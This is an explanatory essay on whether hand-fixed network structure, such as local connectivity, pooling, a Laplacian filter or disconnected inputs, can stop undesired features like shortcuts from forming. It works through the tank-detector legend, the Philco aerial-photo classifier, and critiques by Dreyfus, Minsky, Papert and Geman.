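# Whether fixed architectural constraints can keep undesired features from forming in learned systems

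## What an architectural constraint is, and what it means for a feature not to form

An architectural constraint is a restriction on the structure of a learning system that its designer sets by hand and that training cannot change. Designers usually impose such restrictions to save computation or speed up learning, but they can also use them to keep out an unwanted feature. For example, a designer who does not want an image classifier to react to the overall layout of a scene can wire it so that each part receives only a small patch of the picture. The alternative is to leave the structure open and shape what the system learns through examples, labels, penalties and rewards. The reliability of the structural method depends on exactly what the designer hopes to rule out, and people use the phrase "it cannot learn that" for several different things.

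### What the designer fixes and what training changes

Most learning systems today are neural networks, which consist of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights, adds the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and the last layer gives the output, such as scores for "cat" and "dog". Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over many thousands of steps. Each step compares the network's output with the desired answer on a batch of examples, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it.

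The *architecture* is everything in the network that the designer fixes before training: the units, their connections, their depth (the number of layers) and the operations they perform. The *training signal* is whatever determines how the weights change during training, whether examples, labels, penalties or rewards. The architecture determines the network's *hypothesis space*, which is the set of input-output functions it can compute. Each setting of the weights gives one function in that space. Many of those functions usually fit the training examples equally well, and a learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to learn some of them rather than others.

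Architecture affects what a network learns by ruling out some functions and making some of the others easier to learn. Ghodsi's lecture slides *Deep Learning* describe two common restrictions on image networks as an "infinitely strong prior". A prior is the weight a learner gives each possibility before seeing any data. Enough contrary data will overturn an ordinary prior, but an infinitely strong one gives some possibilities zero weight, which no amount of data can change.

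A *feature* is a property of the input, or an internal computation, that a trained system represents and can use, such as the presence of a vertical edge at a particular point. An *undesired feature* is one the designer does not want the system to represent or rely on.

### Local connectivity, weight sharing and pooling

In a fully connected layer, every unit receives every input, and nothing marks two pixels as neighbours. Shuffling the pixels of all the images in the same way before training would give similar results, according to *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning. Convolutional networks, the classic design for images, add two restrictions. *Local connectivity* means that each unit receives input only from a small neighbourhood. *Weight sharing* means that the same connection weights apply at every position of the input.

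Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* works through how weight sharing and local connectivity reduce the number of weights in a layer. If a row of eight numbers feeds eight units, full connection needs 64 separate weights. Under weight sharing, a weight can depend only on the offset between the input and the unit, which runs from −7 to +7, so 15 weights remain. Local connectivity then keeps only the offsets −1, 0 and +1, leaving three weights, which the layer applies at each position along the row. For an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and a layer of the same size, the same two steps cut a trillion weights to about four million and then, with a neighbourhood of 3 by 3 pixels, to nine.

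Those nine numbers form a filter. With suitable values, it detects edges by responding strongly wherever the image goes from dark to light. Training sets all nine values, but it cannot add a tenth or use different values in different parts of the image.

Pooling, the other common restriction, has no weights. It replaces each small block of responses with their maximum or average. Dive into Deep Learning's *Pooling* moves a single 1 along a row of a 4-by-4 grid of zeros, which is pooled in 2-by-2 blocks. The pooled grid stays the same when the 1 moves from the first column to the second, but changes when the 1 crosses into the next block. Pooling over the whole grid discards position entirely, since the maximum is 1 wherever the response lies.

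One of the textbook's exercises uses this in a small example of exclusion. An image shows a digit in one of nine cells, and the task is to name the cell. Suppose the image wraps around at its edges, so that it has no border, and the network averages each filter's responses over all positions before producing its output. The output is then the same whichever cell the digit is in, so no choice of weights can solve the task.

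Real images have borders, however, and networks commonly surround the images with zeros. A 3-by-3 filter then covers an interior pixel in nine of its placements, a border pixel in six and a corner pixel in four, so the average drops when a pattern reaches the border, and some information about position gets through. This is *leakage*, the passage of information through a structure meant to exclude it. Here it comes from the zero padding, a detail that a diagram of the network would probably leave out.

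### How wide a receptive field grows

Local connectivity limits what a unit receives from the layer directly below, but when layers are stacked, a unit in a higher layer can depend on a wider area of the input. The part of the input that can affect a unit is its *receptive field*. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) point out in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that pixels outside this field have no effect on the unit's value. This is the guarantee that a designer gets from local connectivity.

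With 3-by-3 filters that move one pixel at a time (stride 1), a unit in the first layer has a receptive field 3 pixels wide. A unit in the second layer draws on three neighbouring first-layer units, whose overlapping fields together cover 5 pixels. Each further layer adds one pixel on either side, so after L layers the field is 2L + 1 pixels wide. Many image classifiers take pictures 224 pixels wide, which the field spans only after 112 layers, when it is 225 pixels wide.

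Pooling shortens this a great deal. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the general formula

r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁,

where the sum runs over the layers, kₗ is the width of the filter or pooling block in layer l, and the s terms are the strides of the layers below it. Pooling in 2-by-2 blocks has stride 2. After one such step, neighbouring units stand two input pixels apart, and every later 3-by-3 layer widens the field by four pixels instead of two. After another, it widens the field by eight. With a pooling step after every second 3-by-3 layer, the formula gives these widths:

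| 3-by-3 layers | Width without pooling | Width with pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 9 | 14 |
| 6 | 13 | 32 |
| 8 | 17 | 68 |
| 10 | 21 | 140 |
| 12 | 25 | 284 |

Twelve layers now do what previously took 112. Among image classifiers, Araujo and colleagues computed a receptive field 212 pixels wide for VGG-16, from 2014, and 483 pixels wide for ResNet-50, from 2015, which is more than twice the width of a 224-pixel picture. A network with small filters can therefore still respond to large features, and a designer who wants to confine it to small ones has to choose depth and pooling together. For a network that reconstructs medical images, *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025) gives widths of 49, 143 and 331 pixels at the three shallower depths. All the pixels of the image can interact only at the fourth depth, where the width exceeds 640.

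A narrow receptive field limits the input to each unit, but the last stage of a classifier usually combines units from every position, so the classifier's output depends on the whole picture. The constraint prevents any single unit below that stage from comparing distant pixels, but the last stage can still count how many patches of each kind the picture contains.

Influence is very uneven within the receptive field. Luo and colleagues measured how much a unit's value changes when each pixel changes slightly. Central pixels affect the unit through many more paths across the layers than outer pixels do, so influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. For n layers with filters of width k and equal weights, the curve's standard deviation is √(n(k² − 1)/12). With 112 layers of width-3 filters, that is about 8.6 pixels, so about 95% of the influence along each axis comes from the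 central 35 pixels of a field 225 pixels wide.

The formula assumes a much simplified network, though simulated random networks behaved similarly. However, *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) later reported that in ResNets the region of real influence stops growing as depth increases. Either way, the architecture strictly rules out influence from outside the receptive field but only tends to limit influence from within it.

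The transformer, the design behind current language models, mostly lacks local connectivity. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (for images, small patches), and turns each into a list of numbers. Its central operation, attention, updates each token with a weighted mix of information from other tokens, and the network computes new weights for each input. A single layer can therefore pass information between distant tokens. The usual hard restriction in a language model is that each token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens.

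### Three meanings of "the feature cannot form"

A designer who claims that a feature cannot form in a network may mean that no setting of the weights computes it, that some setting does but training seldom finds it, or that the network represents the feature but its output is unaffected. People easily confuse these meanings, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim that no setting of the weights computes the feature is about the hypothesis space, and it requires a proof. Suppose a designer forces a 3-by-3 filter to stay the same when rotated by a quarter turn. This leaves three free weights, one for the centre, one for the four sides and one for the four corners. The filter's response at a pixel is then the same before and after the image makes a quarter turn about that pixel, so the response cannot distinguish a vertical edge from a horizontal one. This holds for every dataset and training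 signal. Mathematicians have produced such proofs for simple networks since the 1960s. No number of failed training runs can replace the proof, but a single set of weights that computes the feature refutes the claim. A valid proof can still mislead if the network that is built differs from the one in the proof, as it did in the nine-cell task because of the zeros around the border. The proof also covers only the feature as defined, so the network may still be able to compute a close substitute.

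The claim that training seldom finds a feature is about frequency. To test it, an experimenter first shows that some setting of the weights produces the feature, either by constructing the weights by hand or by training the same architecture directly on labels for the feature. The experimenter then trains the architecture on the ordinary signal many times, from different random starting weights, and counts how often the feature appears. The count holds only for those data, that signal and that length of training. For example, pixels near the rim of a receptive field have little influence at the start of training, but Luo and colleagues found that the region of real influence widened as training went on, so a designer who checked only the untrained network would have underestimated that region.

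To show that a network represents a feature without using it, an experimenter has to change the internal activity that carries the feature, leave the rest alone, and see whether the output changes. Pooling again provides a small example. If the numbers 0 to 8 fill a 3-by-3 grid row by row, the maximums of its 2-by-2 windows are 4, 5, 7 and 8. The grid also contains 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6, but small changes to them don't affect the result. Raising the 0 to 10, however, makes it the maximum of its window. A feature that has no effect on the tested inputs can therefore matter on others. An unused feature may be harmless if the designer cares only about behaviour. But if the constraint was meant to keep information confidential, it has already failed, because anyone with access to the internal activity may be able to read the feature.

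Researchers often look for features with a *probe*, a small model trained to read a feature from a network's internal activity. If a probe can tell from the activity which way an edge runs, the activity contains information about the edge's direction in a form that probe can extract. This does not show that the network uses the information. It may not even show that training put the information there, since a flexible probe can compute much of the feature itself. Running the same probe on the raw input and on an untrained network helps check for this. A probe's failure is even weaker evidence, because a larger probe, or one trained on more examples, might succeed on the same activity. So no probe result can establish that a feature is impossible to compute, and only an intervention can establish that the network ignores it.

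### Four kinds of undesired feature

How much a restriction on wiring can achieve also depends on the sort of feature that the designer wants to exclude.

A *shortcut* is an undesired feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. For example, a classifier of chest X-rays might rely on a hospital's mark in the corner of the film because that hospital treated most of the sick patients in the training set. Local connectivity wouldn't prevent this shortcut, since the mark fits inside one patch. It constrains only shortcuts that spread across the image.

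A network can use its remaining inputs to infer information that the designer withheld. Even if a lender removes applicants' ethnicity from the input entirely, for example, a network that receives their postcodes and surnames may infer it. To prevent this, the lender would have to remove those inputs too, along with any legitimate information they carry.

A hidden channel between parts is harder to spot. Suppose a designer jointly trains two parts of a system, one that reads a patient's record and writes a short summary, and another that uses the summary to recommend a treatment. Several summaries may be equally accurate, and the choice among them can carry facts that the designer meant to keep from the second part. The architecture can firmly limit how much information passes, because a ten-bit message distinguishes at most 1,024 cases whatever the two parts learn. But it doesn't limit which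 facts the message carries, and ten bits are enough to convey a diagnosis.

Internal planning or goals are computations rather than properties of the input. A network trained only to choose the next move in a board game might learn to work out several moves ahead, even though its designer built in no search. To prove that an architecture excludes this, or to train a probe to find it, researchers must first specify which patterns of internal activity would count as a plan, which the architecture alone does not determine.

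## The tank-detector story and the network behind it

The best-known example of a network learning the wrong feature is a story about army tanks. In the usual telling, the US Army wants a neural network that can find camouflaged tanks in photographs. Researchers train one on pictures of woods with and without tanks, and it does well on pictures they held back from training, but no better than chance on a new batch. Someone then notices that the researchers had photographed the tanks in one kind of weather and the empty woods in another, so the network has learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. The held-back pictures had the same fault, so testing on them didn't reveal the problem.

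People usually tell the tank-detector story as a warning about data. It is also relevant to architecture, because the real network that most likely inspired it had a heavily restricted structure, including a fixed filter meant to remove differences in brightness. The failure probably never happened, but the surviving descriptions of the design are detailed enough to work out whether such a network could have failed that way.

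### Versions that contradict each other

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart established the printed version of the story in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992). They used it in an argument about how much a network must share with the brain to generalise as people do. They set it in the early days of the perceptron, a family of neural networks, and called it a "legend". In their version, the pictures of tanks came from a sunny day and those of empty woods from a cloudy one, and the network learned to distinguish woods with shadows from woods without. They gave no source. The blogger jefftk noticed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015) that Hubert Dreyfus repeated the story in a 1992 book in nearly the same words, but without "legend".

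Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected more than twenty versions of the story, which differ in nearly every detail. Several reverse the weather, putting the tanks under cloud and the empty woods in sunshine. Some tellers date the events to the 1980s and others to the Gulf War of 1991. The network's task is sometimes to tell American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood cutouts, and one man remembered that the version he heard in 1984 was about pigeons. Depending on the version, the researchers discover the mistake within hours, on a new set of photographs, or during a demonstration for the military.

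Versions of the story disagree about what the network learned, and the restriction needed to prevent it differs for each. In Neil Fraser's 1998 version, the network learned the colour of the sky. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 2011 that it had measured the total amount of light, because someone had developed two rolls of film differently. In a 2012 textbook by Blay Whitby, the photographer photographed the tanks in the morning and the empty range after lunch, and the network learned the angle of the shadows. Cropping out the sky would leave the shadows in place, and a filter that ignores overall brightness would remove the effect of the film development but not the difference in shadows.

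### Fredkin's question

The earliest event anyone has connected with the story is an audience comment at a talk. Edward Fredkin, who ran a company working on computer vision in Los Angeles in the early 1960s, described it in a 2013 email to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Gwern reproduces. Fredkin recalled attending a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where someone presented a paper on training a "random net" to detect tanks in a picture of a field. He stood up and said that the picture with the tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the picture without them from a cloudy day, and suggested that the net had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. Fredkin did not name the speaker or claim that anyone had checked his suggestion.

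Gwern thinks people repeated the suggestion until they took it as fact, then added the failed test to explain how the researchers found out. This is a reconstruction that relies on a fifty-year-old memory, but it accounts for why the versions agree on the punchline and differ on everything leading up to it. Gwern and several others searched for more than five years without finding a primary source for the failure. As jefftk pointed out, many people must have worked on projects of this kind, yet none of them has publicly corrected the story. Their silence would be stronger evidence if the research had been open, but the Army classified the final reports of the project that Gwern considers the likely origin, so a failure could have stayed secret for some time.

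### Candidates for the original network

Several groups were trying to read aerial photographs automatically around that time. Murray (1961), in *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*, tested the Mark I perceptron at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. Its 20-by-20 grid of light sensors registered only black or white, so Murray traced objects from photographs and filled them in as silhouettes. After training on a ship, the machine detected it against a cluttered background in 20 of 24 trials and raised a false alarm in 3 of 24 trials with background alone. Murray described the Mark I as a random perceptron, which fits Fredkin's "random net". But his military targets were ships and aircraft, and the only tanks in his tests were storage tanks, which he represented as a regular grid of dots.

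SRI, a research institute in California, was building a perceptron-type machine with an 8-by-8 grid. *Graphical Data Processing Research Study and Experimental Investigation* describes the machine's mechanical construction as 40% complete. Brain, Childress and colleagues (2021) experimented with removing the grey tones from aerial photographs to leave solid outlines. SRI put their Army report online decades after they wrote it.

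The closest match is an Army-funded project at the electronics company Philco to detect tanks in aerial photographs. A reader pointed jefftk to it in 2017, and Gwern found that even the number of images was similar to the numbers in the story. But Philco's engineers chose their network's wiring deliberately and calculated its weights, so "random net" is an odd description. Two of them, Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, gave a talk called "Target Detection in Aerial Photography" at an engineering conference in August 1964, but nothing confirms that Fredkin heard it or an earlier talk on the same work.

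### The Philco design

*Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (Kanal and Randall, 1964) describes a classifier with two levels. At the first level, small classifiers make separate decisions about local areas of the picture, and the second level combines those decisions. In 1991 recollections that Gwern quotes, Kanal added that the first units had overlapping receptive fields and that all the units were threshold units, which give 1 if their weighted sum exceeds a set value and 0 otherwise. Kanal wrote that the first layer fed "two additional levels", which suggests three levels in total, but the difference does not affect what the network could learn about brightness.

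T. J. Harley, Kanal and Randall give a worked example of the approach in a 1968 paper, reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). The network's input is a window large enough for one tank, made up of 12 by 25 picture elements that each cover a foot of ground. They divide the 300 elements into 27 blocks of 5 by 6, and neighbouring blocks overlap by about half. Each block has its own unit with 30 weights, and a final unit combines the 27 results.

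The designers used these small receptive fields because they had few pictures of enemy vehicles, not because they wanted to keep any feature out. A single weighted sum over the whole window needs 300 weights, and a formula that also includes products of pairs of elements needs close to 45,000, far too many to estimate from a few examples. With blocks, the designers could use the same tank pictures to estimate the weights of all 27 block units, and they set aside separate examples for the final unit. They judged the whole problem to be about as hard as estimating one sum with 57 inputs, 30 for a block and 27 for the final unit.

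They also calculated the weights statistically instead of adjusting them repeatedly in small steps. They argued that, with a fixed set of examples, repeated adjustment could at best reach a result that a suitable calculation on all the examples would give directly. This makes little difference to the danger in the story, because the weights still depended on labelled examples. If every tank example had been bright and every other example dark, the calculation would have favoured brightness just as gradual training would.

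### Whether the network could learn brightness

The local blocks' narrow receptive fields would not on their own have kept the network from detecting overall brightness. If all 30 weights of a block are equal, its unit gives 1 when the block's average brightness is high. The final unit can then count the bright blocks. That count, from 0 to 27, is a crude measure of overall brightness, but it is good enough to separate sunshine from cloud.

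Any protection had to come from an earlier step. The Philco group passed its photographs through a *Laplacian*, a filter that responds to the difference between a pixel and its neighbours, and reduced the pictures to black and white. Harley (1962) and four colleagues were already considering such a filter in a report on their preliminary studies, because it "eliminates absolute brightness scale" (quoted by Gwern), along with gradual changes across the picture that matter little when screening for targets. Training could not alter the filter, so it counts as part of the architecture.

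In its simplest form, the Laplacian of a pixel is

L = left + right + up + down − 4 × centre.

Adding a constant c to every pixel adds 4c through the neighbours and subtracts 4c through the centre, so L stays the same. This holds for every photograph and for any weights in the later units, as long as no pixel hits the limit of what the film can record. A network behind this filter therefore cannot detect an added constant, whatever examples it is trained on.

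Doubling every pixel doubles L. Suppose the designers make a pixel black when L exceeds a threshold t. If t is zero, the black-and-white picture stays the same, because doubling L doesn't change its sign. If t is above zero, the doubled picture has black pixels wherever the original L exceeded t/2, so more of the picture can turn black.

For a single row of pixels, the filter is left + right − 2 × centre. The table applies it to six pixels that cross the edge of a shadow and gives the results for the inner four.

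| Scene | Pixels | Laplacian | Black pixels, t = 0 | Black pixels, t = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny, with a shadow | 100, 100, 100, 40, 40, 40 | 0, −60, 60, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The same plus 50 | 150, 150, 150, 90, 90, 90 | 0, −60, 60, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The same doubled | 200, 200, 200, 80, 80, 80 | 0, −120, 120, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Overcast, no shadow | 70, 70, 70, 70, 70, 70 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 80, doubling the light produces a new black pixel. In a photograph of woodland, stronger light would also push the faint edges of many leaves and branches over the threshold. The blocks would then contain more black, and the final unit could count the dark blocks much as it would have counted the bright ones. The network could therefore recover the brightness of the scene from the number of visible edges.

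Doubling is also the more realistic of the two changes. A surface reflects a fixed share of the light that falls on it, so a stronger sun multiplies the pixel values, while haze adds something closer to a constant. A threshold at zero would solve the problem in principle, but L is close to zero on bare ground, so film grain would turn about half the pixels there black at random. A cleaner solution is to take the logarithm of every pixel before applying the filter. Doubling a pixel then adds the constant log 2 to its value, and the Laplacian removes constants.

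Gwern doubted that the Philco network could have learned overall brightness, but also found the 1964 account of the Laplacian step hard to follow. Without knowing the threshold, we can only partly justify that doubt. The design certainly kept the network from detecting a constant added to every pixel, but it kept the network from detecting stronger sunlight only if the threshold was zero or another step corrected for the change.

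### What the filter leaves in place

Even with a threshold at zero, shadows produce black pixels at their edges. In the table, the sunny row has one such pixel in all three kinds of light, and the overcast row has none. An edge a few pixels long fits inside a block of 5 by 6, so a first-level unit could respond to it, and the final unit could count the blocks in which it appears. A network of this design could therefore have told sunny days from cloudy ones by their shadows, as the network does in the Dreyfus brothers' telling.

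So a restriction can exclude one cue and leave another that carries the same information. The filter acts on the level of light, but the designer is worried about the weather, which changes a photograph in several ways. To exclude the weather by structure alone, the designer would have to think of each of those ways and find a filter for it. Some of these filters would also remove evidence of the tank. For example, one that erased all shadows would erase the tank's shadow, which may be the clearest sign of a camouflaged vehicle seen from above.

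The Philco network's photographs and task protected it better than its filter did. Gwern observed that the pictures appear to have been taken in similar, possibly controlled, lighting, and from too low an altitude for clouds to get between the camera and the ground. If the light was the same with and without tanks, neither brightness nor shadows could predict the label, so the choice of filter hardly mattered.

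The machine was meant to search within each photograph, whereas the network in the story gives a single answer for the whole picture. In the 1968 example, the machine tests each of a million positions in a frame in 60 orientations for 100 kinds of target, or six billion decisions per frame. Harley, Kanal and Randall wanted no more than one false alarm in 100 frames. A detector that responded to sunshine would have raised alarms all over every sunny frame, with or without a tank. They calculated that about 300 target-free frames without a false alarm would confirm the requirement with 95% confidence, but if all 300 were overcast, the test could still miss a detector that responded to sunshine.

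Little more is known about how well the network worked in practice than about its supposed failure. Kanal wrote in 1991 that it did "well enough in practice" for the Army to classify the final reports, but he was a designer recalling his own project, and he gave no error rates. The case therefore can't be used to estimate how often restrictions of this kind keep a network from learning shortcuts. The calculation about brightness and shadows is more reliable because it depends only on the filter and the units.

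The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich has described a similar mistake that did happen in one of his own projects, and Gwern includes it among the real examples. His group trained a classifier to recognise 54 classes of insects. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one class at a time, and different bubbles formed on different days. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a map of the image regions that influenced it showed that it was responding to the bubbles and ignoring the insects. A small bubble has a sharp outline and takes up little space, so a Laplacian would not remove it and it could fit inside a narrow receptive field. Dietterich advised randomising the order of the photographs even when nobody knows what needs controlling for, because this breaks the link between the label and whatever changes from day to day, including bubbles, brightness and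 shadows.

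## Critics of learning machines on built-in structure

In 1992, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus used the tank story to illustrate an argument they had published four years earlier about using a network's architecture to control what it learns. They thought that a network with an open structure may generalise in ways nobody wanted, but that restricting the structure limits the network to generalisations its designer foresaw. If they were right, a designer who uses structure to exclude an undesired feature also reduces the network's ability to adapt.

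### The Dreyfus dilemma

Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1988), in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, say all network researchers agree that an intelligent network must generalise. Given enough examples that share an output, it should produce that output for new inputs of the same type. But the examples don't determine what counts as the same type. When a network gives an unexpected answer, its designer may call this a failure to generalise, but one could equally say that the new input revealed that the network had been using a different definition of the type all along.

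Sequence puzzles in intelligence tests have the same ambiguity. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, uses the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue it with 10, but the formula

f(n) = 2n + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for any value of c, because the added term is zero at the first four positions. At the fifth position it gives 10 + 24c, which is 10 if c is 0 and 42 if c is 4/3. A learner that can use only straight lines has to answer 10.

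According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, network designers decide in advance which generalisations are acceptable, then try to build an architecture that can compute only those. A few examples may still leave several possible generalisations, but after enough examples only one remains, and the network then gives what its designer regards as the right output.

The architecture then also prevents the network from ever finding certain other generalisations. The Dreyfuses accept this for toy problems, where nobody disputes what a reasonable generalisation is. In real situations, they argue, much of human intelligence is the ability to generalise in ways that suit the context. A network confined to a predefined class of responses has only the intelligence that its designer built in for one context, and lacks the common sense to adapt to others. The learner that can use only straight lines has this problem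 if the fifth number in the sequence is 42, because no further data will let it fit the sequence.

### Excluding one generalisation without approving the rest

The claim about examples is sound for any task in which training can't cover every possible input. There are 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible black-and-white images of just 16 by 16 pixels, so something other than the examples has to determine what the network does with images it wasn't trained on. But this doesn't mean that a designer who wants to exclude one generalisation must first list all the acceptable ones.

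Suppose a tank detector has three yes-or-no inputs, which record whether a picture contains a tank-shaped outline, whether it contains shadows, and whether it is bright. These inputs have eight combinations, which allow 2⁸ = 256 functions from inputs to yes-or-no answers. If the designer disconnects the brightness input, four combinations and 2⁴ = 16 functions remain. The designer has excluded 240 functions without having to examine or approve any of the 16 that remain.

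Suppose, as in the story, that every training picture of a tank is sunny and every picture of empty woods is cloudy. All three inputs are "yes" for the tanks and "no" for the woods. With brightness connected, 64 functions fit these examples. With brightness disconnected, only four do: the network can use the outline alone, use the shadows alone, require both, or accept either. It can still use shadows, as the Philco network could with its filter. To rule out shadows too, the designer could disconnect the shadow input, or add pictures of tanks without shadows and shadows without tanks.

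So the dilemma applies to a designer who expects the architecture alone to force the one correct generalisation, since that requires a very narrow hypothesis space. It is a much weaker objection to a designer who wants to exclude a single feature. Excluding the feature still limits adaptation somewhat, because one of the 240 excluded functions is a sensible rule for changing weather. That rule requires both an outline and a shadow in bright pictures, since a tank in sunshine casts a shadow, and accepts an outline alone in dim pictures.

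The same essay makes a more troublesome point for designers, that a network's internal units need not correspond to any feature the designer has a word for. Dreyfus and Dreyfus noted that in a network Geoffrey Hinton had trained on family relationships, some units roughly matched features that people use, such as generation and nationality, but most had no such interpretation. From some random starting weights, the network seemed to learn the relationships without any obvious use of these features. One can always describe a unit as detecting whatever set of inputs activates it, but a single additional training example may change that set.

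An architectural guarantee has to refer to things that exist before training, such as inputs and connections. A designer can guarantee that no unit receives the brightness reading, but can guarantee that no unit represents the weather only if they can say which functions of the inputs count as representing it.

### What broad training has changed

In 1992, Dreyfus and Dreyfus expected unrestricted networks to fare badly too, because a network open to every way of associating inputs with outputs would face a version of the commonsense problem that had defeated rule-based AI. Current language models are strong evidence against this forecast. Their designers did not define a family of approved answers for each context, yet a single network can translate a letter, find a fault in a program and explain a joke without changing its weights.

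Much of the 1988 argument still holds despite this success. It was about networks whose designers had confined them to predefined responses. Language models gained their range by avoiding such confinement, so they aren't evidence that a tightly restricted network can adapt. Because they aren't confined in this way, they may also apply an unexpected definition of "the same type" to inputs unlike those they trained on.

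The best reply to the Dreyfuses is that designers can combine a firm restriction with broad training. Most language models already have such a restriction, since no token can receive information from later tokens, and they still adapt to a wide range of tasks. A restriction limits adaptation when it removes information that the tasks need.

In 1988, the brothers also made the stronger claim that "perhaps" a network must have the size, architecture and starting connections of a human brain to share our sense of appropriate generalisation. They added that to learn humanlike associations from its own experience, it would also need our desires and emotions and a humanlike body. In the 1992 article, they dropped the "perhaps", added socialisation to the requirements, and offered the tank legend as an illustration.

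One story about a failure can't establish that all these conditions are necessary. In the three-input example, a few more kinds of photograph would correct the mistake without making the network any more like a brain. The Dreyfuses allowed an exception for isolated domains such as chess, where bodily needs and social behaviour matter little. As a remedy, they also suggested ordering the training so that a network first learns rules and concepts, as a human beginner does, and then learns from many cases. They thought students who receive similar early teaching start with similar connections, which would explain why experts with different experience tend to agree.

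Language models weaken the claim about architecture, because a transformer's wiring has little in common with a brain's. They weaken the claim about socialisation less, because people wrote most of the text these models learn from and often rate their answers. Training therefore exposes the models to many human judgements about what is relevant, which a defender of the Dreyfuses could reasonably call a substitute for socialisation. But then the models' agreement with people comes from the training signal, and a designer can't expect to get it by copying the brain's structure alone.

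### Why leaving the structure open is also a choice

Marvin Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, criticised network researchers for using as little structure as possible in the hope of building machines that would suit every purpose. He argued that even a seemingly neutral architecture contains an assumption about which things are similar, so a designer who finds restrictions too limiting cannot switch to an architecture with no assumptions. A fully connected layer, for example, ignores which pixels are neighbours, which is itself an assumption about images, and usually a poor one.

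Minsky used logical expressions to illustrate the effect of representation. For four statements, A, B, C and D, "at least one is true" can be written as "A or B or C or D". In the same form, "at least two are true" is a list of six pairs, and "at least three are true" is a list of four triples. The three expressions have no terms in common, so a program that compares them term by term will detect no resemblance. If the program instead represents each expression by the number of statements that must be true, the expressions become 1, 2 and 3, and their resemblance is obvious.

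Counting can also exclude a feature completely. A network that receives only the number of true statements can't distinguish A and B being true from C and D being true. More often, a representation makes features easier or harder to learn without excluding them. Minsky wrote that the further a feature lies from the surface of a representation, the harder it is to respond to. So a designer who leaves the structure open still makes some features harder to learn than others, but doesn't choose which ones and has no guarantee against any of them forming.

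Like the Dreyfuses, Minsky thought that similarity depends on purpose. Two armchairs of the same shape are equivalent to someone sitting in them, but not to someone carrying them upstairs. He proposed combining several representations in one system, with other parts to manage them, so that the system could switch when one representation stopped working. This would help the system adapt, but it makes undesired features harder to exclude. A feature missing from one representation may be present in another, so the designer has to remove it from all of them or control what passes between them.

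Seymour Papert, who wrote *Perceptrons* with Minsky, objected to general verdicts on learning machines. In *One AI or Many?* (Papert, 1988), he recommended asking what networks are good for instead of whether they are good. His example was a small network that learned to tell whether two binary inputs differ. The task has only four cases, yet the network needed 2,232 repetitions of its training cycle. Papert wanted a theory of why this task was hard for this machine, rather than a general impression based on its success or its slowness.

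Papert recalled that his own intuitions had been unreliable. Even after he and Minsky had worked on perceptrons for many years, it sometimes took them years more to prove a conjecture or find the flaw in it. A designer who feels sure that an architecture can't learn some feature should be cautious until there is a proof.

### How much structure a learner needs

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, used statistics to argue that hard tasks require built-in structure. Imagine training the same kind of network many times, each time on a new random sample of examples. For a given input, let f be the network's answer, which varies with the sample, let g be the best possible answer, and let E stand for the average over all samples. The average squared error is then

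E[(f − g)²] = (E[f] − g)² + E[(f − E[f])²].

The squared *bias*, (E[f] − g)², measures how far the networks' average output is from the best one. The *variance*, E[(f − E[f])²], measures how much their outputs differ from sample to sample.

Suppose the best answer is 10. A restricted learner that always answers 8 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance, so its error is 4. A flexible learner that answers 4 for half the samples and 16 for the other half averages 10, so it has no bias, but its variance is 36, and so is its error. The restricted learner has a much lower error even though it can never give the right answer.

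In 1992 the Dreyfuses warned of a similar instability. They said networks could agree on all their training cases and differ "completely" on new ones because of details such as their starting weights. Their warning is too strong for new inputs of a familiar kind. If two networks each classify 98% of the same test pictures correctly, they must agree on at least 96% of them. But this doesn't limit how much they can disagree about pictures of another kind.

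With enough examples, a sufficiently flexible learner can reduce both bias and variance. Geman and colleagues argued that hard problems in perception would require far too many examples, and that designers should deliberately introduce bias instead. They called a bias harmless if it still allows the learner to represent the best function or a good approximation to it.

They demonstrated this on 16-by-16-pixel images of handwritten digits. One simple method classifies a new digit by finding the most similar stored examples. When they measured similarity by counting the pixels that differed, the method did about as well as a neural network trained on the same task. Errors fell significantly when they instead measured how far one digit had to be deformed to match another, ignoring horizontal and vertical shifts. The new measure built in knowledge about handwriting that the other methods had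 to learn from examples.

From arguments and experiments like this, Geman and colleagues concluded that designers must build in important properties, though experience might tune them later. Their extreme case was a machine whose wired-in representation of an object stays the same however the object is presented. Such a machine would only have to learn a label for each object, but it couldn't tell whether the object was upside down. This guarantees the result for someone who wants to exclude orientation. But the same machine would confuse 6 with 9, which illustrates the drawback that worried the Dreyfuses.

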